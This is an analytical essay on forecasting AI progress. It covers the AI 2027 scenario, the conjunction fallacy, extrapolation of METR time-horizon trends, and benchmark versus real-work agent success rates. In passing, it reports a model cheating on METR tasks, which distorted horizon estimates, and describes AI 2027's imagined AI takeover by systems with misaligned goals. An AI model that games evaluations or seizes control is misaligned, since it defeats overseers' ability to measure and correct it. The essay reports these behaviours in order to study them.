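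But any equally detailed story also has a low probability, including one in which AI stalls and office life goes on much as before. Whatever happens over the next decade, an exact description of it written today would look very unlikely, so the low probability is not evidence that AI will progress slowly. The objection matters most if detail makes people overestimate a story's probability, and there is experimental evidence that it does.

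### The conjunction fallacy

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. It can't be more probable, because every case of both is also a case of A. Their best-known problem describes Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. Most people rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". When the researchers left out the description, almost everyone got it right.

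People also make the mistake when the added detail helps to explain the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. 58% chose the second, although it excludes every younger man with a heart attack. In another version, the person over 55 was an unrelated man, so his age couldn't help to explain the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

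They then tested scenarios by asking 245 students in April 1982 to estimate the chances of various events in 1983, on a scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

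Professional forecasters did no better. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman gave similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom worked as analysts for companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The averages were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension, so the forecasters rated the more detailed story more than three times as likely. In a second pair of questions, they gave 0.22% to a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

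No forecaster saw both versions of a question, so none of them gave contradictory answers. Those who read only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland, which would be a failure of imagination more than of logic. But at least one of the averages must be badly wrong. If 0.47% was about right for the invasion and suspension together, then 0.14% was less than a third of the right figure for the suspension alone. If 0.14% was right, the longer story led its readers to overestimate.

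A reader of *AI 2027* is in a similar position. The story may show a path to superhuman AI by 2030 that the reader had overlooked, which is a good reason to raise an estimate of the chance of superhuman AI by that date. It may also seem likely just because it is vivid. Lifland hoped a scenario would feel more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and Alexander's rewriting presumably helped, but people also tend to overestimate the likelihood of stories that feel this way. One precaution is to estimate the chance of the broad outcome before reading, then make sure the estimate for the detailed version is lower.

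Tversky and Kahneman also identified a bias towards scenarios in which plans succeed. A plan succeeds through one chain of likely steps but can fail in many ways, each unlikely. Suppose five things could delay superhuman AI, each with an independent 10% chance of happening: a chip shortage, a war over Taiwan, a financial crash, strict regulation and an unexpected technical obstacle. The chance of at least one is 41%. A scenario about any one of them would still seem far-fetched beside a story in which everything goes to plan.

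The two psychologists accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

### What can hold when details fail

Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more often right than specific ones, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each one is improbable. The team therefore tried to write the most plausible story they could at that level of detail.

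A story that takes the most likely event at every point will have fewer surprises than a typical future. In Lifland's example, something very surprising has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely option will never include a surprise, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still has too few surprises.

The trade-off makes sense, but readers can't easily tell which parts of the story reflect the team's real views. Lifland said they gave those views on the main points, such as the timing, whether AIs would share human goals and how far governments would get involved, and then filled in details they knew were unlikely. Vance's election and an AI takeover both appear simply as events in the story.

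Kokotajlo replies that events can broadly resemble the scenario even if its details are wrong. This defense works for some details. Lifland considers human extinction "overdetermined" once AIs with the wrong goals run everything, so the specific biological weapon hardly matters to the argument. But the scenario depends on other steps. If automated coding doesn't speed up research enough to produce superintelligence within about a year, the rest of the timetable will be wrong too.

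The AI Futures Project starts its war games in April 2027 because it sees that as the last period in the scenario that feels close to a robust prediction. Governments sometimes do nothing and let the leading company take power. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others, and a few games end in a third world war. The games are not a random sample of futures, but they show that players who start from the same situation can reach very different outcomes, which suggests limits on how far the scenario's broad course can be trusted.

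Another risk is that people will stretch "broadly similar" to fit whatever happens, unless someone defines it beforehand. Speed is one part they can measure, and the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimates that events are moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted.

Detail is more clearly useful for finding gaps in an argument. While writing an earlier, unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo realised that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to demand regulation. The team also learned something about how much governments would have to change when it struggled to write a long slowdown. But a writer's failure to imagine an outcome is weak evidence that it can't happen. The same group later wrote a much longer delay in *AI 2040*, though they had to assume America would act with unusual wisdom to make it work.

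Dated details also let forecasters see when their scenarios diverge and later check who was right. To encourage disagreement, the *AI 2027* team offered $100 for an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative. Kokotajlo said that a scenario contest drew only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. Readers therefore had few rival scenarios to compare with *AI 2027*.

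### The year in the title

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when the team started writing in January 2024. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that they kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it "would be annoying". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance that AI would move at least that quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues said in a footnote that the scenario showed "something like our mode", but the title gave only the year.

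In January 2026 several newspapers reported on the group's new forecasting model. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns in ‘doom timeline’* correctly described 2027 as the old project's most likely year for automated coding, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. But it compared 2027 with the new model's dates, the 2030s for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence, and reported "about a three-year delay". The Guardian wrote that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story that also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

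The AI Futures Project objected that the newspapers had mixed up mode and median, and had also presented the new model's results as Kokotajlo's view, although the default results on the model's website used Lifland's inputs. Lifland's median for AGI was already 2031 when *AI 2027* came out, so about half of what looked like a seven-year delay, from 2027 to 2034, was a gap that already existed.

Comparing medians with medians still shows a substantial revision. If 2028 means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years in nine months, and Lifland's by about three and a half, to January 2035. The three-year change reported by The Independent was therefore close to the actual one, even though it started from the wrong number. In a comment on its correction, the AI Futures Project said it had contacted every publication. Only one replied, and it denied that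 its article contained any errors.

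## How does extending a trend produce a date?

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster needs to know a quantity's current level, its growth rate and the level that would matter. The AI Futures Project used this method in the model whose results newspapers compared with *AI 2027*. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains that the model originally predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending a trend in METR's measurements of *time horizons*, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

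### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Of these, 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. One three-second task is to tell from four file names which file is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data into another format and write a program that does it.

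Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks. For the others, they used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person.

Each AI model then tried every task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the team fitted a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

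p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.86. It would complete 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 2.4-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 60-hour tasks. So a model with a 12-hour horizon would still fail some shorter tasks. The hours measure how long a person would take, so the horizon isn't the time an agent can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out.

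Finally, the team plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. On a logarithmic scale every doubling is a step of the same size, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Across all the models, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

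Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks of a given length happen to be easy for AI, every horizon comes out too high, which raises the whole line without making it steeper. A reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that stronger programmers did the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

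### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the date follows from a short formula:

date = start date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two horizons. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of 12 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The target is 167 hours, a working month. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees often become useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. Dividing 167 by 12 gives 13.9, or 3.8 doublings.

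METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times: 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for the full series since 2019. At 131 days per doubling, 3.8 doublings take 498 days and end in June 2027. The table adds two targets that *The Customer Is the Builder* also uses, a working week and a working year.

| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
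|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | July 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |

METR published the doubling times in January 2026, but the 12-hour estimate came after a correction in March that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The correction would make the trend line a little flatter, so the dates in the table are probably slightly too early. The effect should be small, since a 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling.

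Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's chart on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and the trend was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

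As a rough check, growth from 12 hours to about 40 in the seven months between the two releases means a doubling about every 120 days, which is closest to the 131-day column. But METR changed its tasks in between, so the new tasks could account for part of the growth. If the calculation restarts from 40 hours in September 2026 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, it reaches a working month in April 2027.

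### What moves the date

The choice of starting year moves the date of the working month by 13 months in the table. A long record averages out unusually good and bad models, but it also includes years when companies built AI differently. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the working month around mid-2029 using their full record, and around 2027 using only the models of 2024 and early 2025. There were only seven of those recent models, and the team had little confidence in the earlier date. Later models have been closer to the faster trend. At 207 days per doubling, o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would have grown to about five hours by February 2026, well below the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6.

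The slope also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore dropped from 165 days to 131, though the models hadn't changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's 228 tasks, finds that the time a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes falls inside that range and the newest models' horizons are far above it, so the kink may distort a line drawn through both.

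Requiring a higher success rate delays the date. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%, though they doubled at almost the same pace. If the gap is fivefold, the horizon must double another 2.3 times before a model can complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. At 131 days per doubling, the date moves from June 2027 to April 2028.

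*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also points out this gap. Even in a very simple model, where an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be about a seventieth, or ten minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure success rates of 95% or more with any confidence, so forecasters have no measured trend to extend for work that has to be right nearly every time.

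People also disagree about whether growth is exponential or faster. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 131 days and each later one is 10% shorter. The horizon would then reach a working month in April 2027, only two months earlier than with constant doubling times, and a working year in January 2028 instead of September 2028. It would become infinite in September 2029, because the doubling times add up to a finite total of 131 ÷ 0.1 = 1,310 days. Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, because it could match people on tasks of any length.

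So a 10% change that barely affects next year's forecast can determine the forecast for the end of the decade, and a few years of noisy data can't show whether the change is real. *AI 2027* came with a faster-than-exponential curve that has already failed. It had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. In *tdko's shortform*, the forum user tdko noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes that August and called this strong evidence against the curve. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of just under five hours, so its 80% horizon must have been well short of four. A faster-than-exponential curve that bends upward more gently could still fit the data.

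The AI Futures Project now considers this dispute one of the "huge weaknesses" of extending time horizons. The other is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A forecaster could correctly predict when AI will reach a 167-hour horizon and still be wrong by years about when coding will be automated.

### Where the measurements run out

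To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks hard enough for models to fail. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with an estimate of 12 hours and an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed that the result was "extremely noisy".

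This noise matters as much as the choice of starting year. At 131 days per doubling, extending the trend from 5 hours gives a working month in November 2027, while extending it from 66 hours gives July 2026. July has passed, and the later figure of about a week for GPT-6 Astra suggests that 66 hours was far too high. The longer tasks in METR's November update should reduce the noise, although METR had to estimate how long people would take on them.

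In June 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is at least 4.6 doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days. METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The lowest seems closest to what a customer who wants honest work would get. Leaving out the runs with cheating probably overstates the model's ability, because it may cheat more on tasks it can't otherwise do.

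The trend line omits some models. METR says on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip releases because its capacity is limited. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's practice of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, so the strongest models don't affect its fitted line. It gives a range for each date by resampling its models 10,000 times. It acknowledges that this range reflects which models happened to be in the sample and ignores the uncertainty in the tasks.

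Kwa and colleagues also acknowledged the limits of their 80% interval for when AI could do tasks that take a person a working month. The interval was about two years wide, but it left out possible changes in the trend and whether the test tasks resemble real work, which together accounted for most of their uncertainty. The second doubt is serious because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

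### Why a trend might continue

A forecaster who extends a trend needs a reason to expect it to continue. One reason is that the causes of past progress are still at work. Companies keep adding computing power, and they order chips and build data centres years ahead. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. Progress also comes from many separate improvements, so the failure of one idea may have little effect on the overall trend.

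Expecting a slowdown without a specific reason can make a forecast too low. In early March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a colleague of METR's evaluation team, withdrew a forecast for the end of the year. Its author no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by then. Extending the trend from Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 131 days, would have given a horizon of nearly 70 hours.

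The broadest evidence comes from older technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 66 of them, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and dropped the other 13, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Because they made this selection after seeing the complete records, technologies whose progress stalled may be under-represented, which would make trends look more dependable than they seemed at the time.

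Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and nₜ is a random shock. The shocks last, so if a breakthrough cuts the cost by an extra 20% this year, the forecast for every later year also falls by 20%. A forecaster who fits an ordinary line instead expects the cost to return to that line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

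The calculation works like a random walk because it starts from the latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, instead of the fitted line. This makes sense if that model really was ahead of the trend. If its 12-hour measurement was partly error, the next model won't have the same advantage, and the forecast dates are too early.

### Errors five and ten years ahead

From the random walk, Farmer and Lafond derived how far a forecast should miss:

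average squared error = (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecast looks τ years ahead and uses m years of past changes. The formula gives the square of the typical error, measured in yearly shocks, so a result of 4 means a typical miss of two shocks. It includes τ because new shocks pile up every year, however good the data. It includes τ²/m because the forecaster has to estimate the drift, and a mistake in that estimate adds to the error every year.

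METR's record covers about seven years. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 7 years of data | Typical error with 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 shocks | 1.0 shocks |
| 5 | 3.6 shocks | 2.5 shocks |
| 10 | 6.0 shocks | 3.7 shocks |

To turn this into dates for AI, assume that a typical yearly shock to the time horizon is one doubling. The typical error five years ahead would then be 3.6 doublings, or 15 months at 131 days per doubling. Ten years ahead, it would be 6 doublings, or 26 months.

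Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by going back to each year in the records, forecasting from the five previous yearly changes and comparing the forecasts with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Applied to the AI example, this raises the typical errors to about 22 months and three years. Forecasts also improved with more years of data, up to the 16 years they could test, which supports using METR's slower full-series trend. Over the longest periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

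The AI errors could easily be even larger. In Farmer and Lafond's data, faster technologies also had bigger shocks, and none of them improved nearly as fast as time horizons. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by 57% a year, so a dollar bought about 2.3 times as much sequencing each year as the year before. At 131 days per doubling, the time horizon grows almost sevenfold in a year. If the relation between speed and shocks held that far outside the data, a typical shock would be about two doublings and all the errors would double.

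The trend is hard to interpret when extended ten years. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon passes that length in August 2030 if it doubles every 131 days, and in late 2032 if it doubles every 196 days. By early 2036, the 131-day trend gives a horizon of about 1.5 million working years. No one can time a person on such a task, so the number has no clear meaning. The method gives dates for the next few years, but a claim about 2036 needs another basis, such as a view of what happens once AI can do the longest tasks that people do.

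### When trends break

Extending even a steady trend can produce a wrong forecast. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, yet Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. One reason was that prices had strayed far from the trend in the early 2000s.

Growth rates can change quickly, as happened with the computing power used to train AI. Kwa and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that its growth sped up around 2010. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, writing for OpenAI, reported that the amount used in training had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That pace, more than elevenfold a year, couldn't last. If a training run cost $10 million in 2018 and the price of computing halved every two years (both figures are invented), the leading run of 2023 would have cost about $360 billion at that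 pace, roughly what Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together were planning to spend in a year by early 2025.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly, for a similar reason. Since 2024, companies have trained models heavily by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this can do ten times as much by raising its total computing power by 9%. Once the share reaches 50%, doing ten times as much requires 5.5 times the total. The paper forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

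Because of such limits, a forecaster might relate AI's abilities to computing power instead of time. Forecasters of older technologies can likewise extend costs over time or use an *experience curve*, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that experience curves forecast only slightly better and that the two methods usually missed in the same direction. They give almost the same answer while production grows steadily. For AI, too, the two approaches should differ mainly when the growth of computing power changes, and the forecaster then has to predict how much companies will spend.

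The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, depends less on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. METR's horizons have also grown faster since 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which shows no further break in the trend.

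The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a November 2026 METR report, which estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's internal version of the index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The interval for that estimate is 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's wider range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that the scores include three models better than any the public has seen.

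If the new rate lasts, a score that was two years away at the old rate is 13 months away, or 9 to 16 months using the narrower interval. But the new rate has lasted only about a year and applies to one company. The public index may not show the faster rate because Anthropic hasn't released its best models, because Anthropic was catching up with competitors who were moving at the usual pace, or for both reasons.

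An index is also harder to turn into a date that matters. At 15 points a year, the best score would reach about 240 in the autumn of 2031, but that score doesn't correspond to any particular job or task. A 167-hour horizon at least describes work that a person could do in a month.

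## Do benchmark trends tell us what AI will do in real work?

An AI system with a month-long time horizon might still be unable to do somebody's job for a month, because few employees spend a month on a single task that someone else has fully specified. Benjamin Todd, in *The most important graph in AI*, points out that even getting a shelf installed involves choosing a design that suits the room, hiring a contractor, agreeing on a price and checking the work. He thinks current AI is very bad at all of this, but that the time horizon graph suggests "that's about to change".

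There is good reason to expect that an AI that can finish test tasks of several weeks can also do real work. Such tasks require planning, noticing mistakes and keeping track of the goal, and most jobs require the same abilities. The inference fails if jobs also require things that the tests leave out.

### What the tests leave out

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin quotes its list of differences in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good answer would be. No task involves working with or against other AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. When METR first published the trend, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it said that models still couldn't reliably do relatively low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's,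 and that the link between its measurements and real-world impact was unclear.

Automatic scoring also affects what AI companies can teach their models. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. Companies therefore train models most effectively on the kind of task that METR can most easily test, so scores can rise faster than usefulness even if nobody cheats.

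Some of the rise in scores may also come from developers working towards the tests. Sarma and colleagues report that test questions have turned up in training data across widely used benchmarks, and that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. They recommend tests with new questions every month and secret questions under strict access controls. Those measures would deal with leaks, but the tests would still be limited to questions that somebody can mark.

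Benchmarks' lack of context is harder to fix. Lee observes that tasks at work are often tied to other tasks, that their goals may change, and that people can disagree about whether they were done well. OpenAI tried to get closer to such work with GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from across the American economy that took hundreds of experts to build. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI praises the care that went into GDPval but still regards benchmarks as a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate automation. It compares using them to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is good there, even though the keys may be elsewhere.

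METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the change and wasn't surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America. The staff who judged the designs have demanding standards and limited time, so "useful" may have been hard to achieve. But designing evaluations is part of AI research, and the models that failed at it belong to the generation that METR credits with week-long software tasks.

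There is also evidence that AI can do long pieces of work outside a benchmark. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, left by Epoch AI to work alone for 14 hours, built a software package that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. The computing cost $251. A single success shows that such work is possible, but not how often AI would succeed. The wide range also suggests that all such comparisons with human working time are imprecise. The difference between 2 and 17 weeks is about three doublings, or nearly a year of progress on METR's recent trend.

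### Agents inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence of a gap between benchmarks and real work comes from AI companies, which can observe their own researchers handing work to coding agents. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for such work from January to July. It used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The tasks are real, but leaving out those with uncertain outcomes may exclude much of the work that depends on judgement.

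The success rates rose over those months, but researchers still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work made a large difference:

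| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure, and dates them from August to October. Suppose an experiment requires an agent to launch a training run, monitor it, analyse the result and write it up. If success at each stage is independent of the others, the agent would complete all four without help only 11% of the time. If a researcher stepped in at the launch, the success rate would rise to 32%. This is one reason agents can be very useful to an expert and still be far from replacing one.

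Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared these data with the benchmark trend. Google had published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. By Naam's reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. METR hadn't measured the newest models at that success rate, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. His benchmark estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real tasks. He found that the original *AI 2027* forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

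If METR measured GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week (about 40 hours) at 50% success, its horizon at 80% success would be 7 to 10 hours, because the 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter. Nine hours is therefore a reasonable estimate for the benchmark at 80% success.

The 16-minute figure is less certain. It includes an upward adjustment because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. It also lies well outside the ranges for which OpenAI stated its success rates in words. However, the type of curve that METR fits to its own test results gives the same figure without any adjustment. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the middle of OpenAI's two ranges, such a curve through October's success rates of 46% and 35% reaches 80% at 16 minutes. According to Naam, the unadjusted figure is lower than that, so agents must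 fail more short tasks than this curve predicts.

Part of the gap may come from how human time is measured. METR mostly timed skilled programmers who were new to the problem, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, that could explain a tenfold difference, leaving a gap of only about threefold. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, which could mean either an expert or a newcomer to the problem.

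### A fixed gap or a growing one

The size of the gap matters less to a forecaster than whether it is growing. If AI at work always lags the benchmark by a factor of 33, it is five doublings behind, and at METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling it would reach today's benchmark level in a year and a half. A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings, which would take two years at that pace, or about three and a half years at the slowest rate in METR's record, 196 days per doubling. At worst, a forecast of 2029 would move to 2032 or 2033, which is too short a delay to justify dismissing the method.

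But if real work improves more slowly than the benchmark, adding a fixed delay cannot correct the forecast. Naam argues that this has happened. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, and that the gap is widening every month. Google's chart covers only one period, so the claim about growth depends entirely on OpenAI's data.

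Fitting METR's curve to the March figures as well as October's gives some support to Naam, but only at the higher success rate:

| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents' 50% time horizon grew nearly as fast on OpenAI's real work as on METR's tests. Their 80% horizon barely grew, because the fitted curve became flatter between March and October, but four percentages are too few to show that it really flattened. Two curves with the same slope in both months come within two percentage points of every figure. With those curves, both horizons double about every three and a half months, which matches the benchmark. The 80% horizon then reaches a working month in 2029, whereas the curves used in the table put that around 2041.

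Naam's estimate has an advantage over this rough calculation because he used the monthly series, and his lower figure for short tasks fits the flatter curve better. But five months is a brief period, and the tasks were changing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If researchers learned which requests tend to work, the figures exaggerate the agents' progress. In September, though, OpenAI said that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If requests within each range became harder, the figures would make progress look too slow.

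An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could fulfil. Suppose 15% of requests are hopeless because they are ambiguous or the tools fail. An agent must then complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, which it can do only when they are very short. If 20% are hopeless, it must complete every remaining task. Naam says his adjustment for this makes little difference to his conclusions. But hopeless requests do affect what the slow growth means, because a company can often repair its tools or write clearer requests much sooner than it can build a better model. Some ambiguity will remain, since working out what a colleague wants is part of most jobs.

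There is therefore good evidence that the gap is large, and suggestive evidence that it is widening. A forecaster who extends METR's trend to predict real work should add at least a year or two, and should give some probability to dependable work being on its own, much slower trend.

### The cost of checking

An agent that fails half the time can still save time if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a researcher would need H hours to do a task alone, and C hours to brief an agent and check what it produces. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the researcher does the task personally whenever it fails, the expected time is

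C + (1 − p) × H

Delegating saves time as long as C, the time spent on briefing and checking, is less than p × H, the success rate times the hours the task would take a researcher. For a three-hour task, this limit doubled with the success rate, from 41 minutes at March's 23% to 83 minutes at October's 46%.

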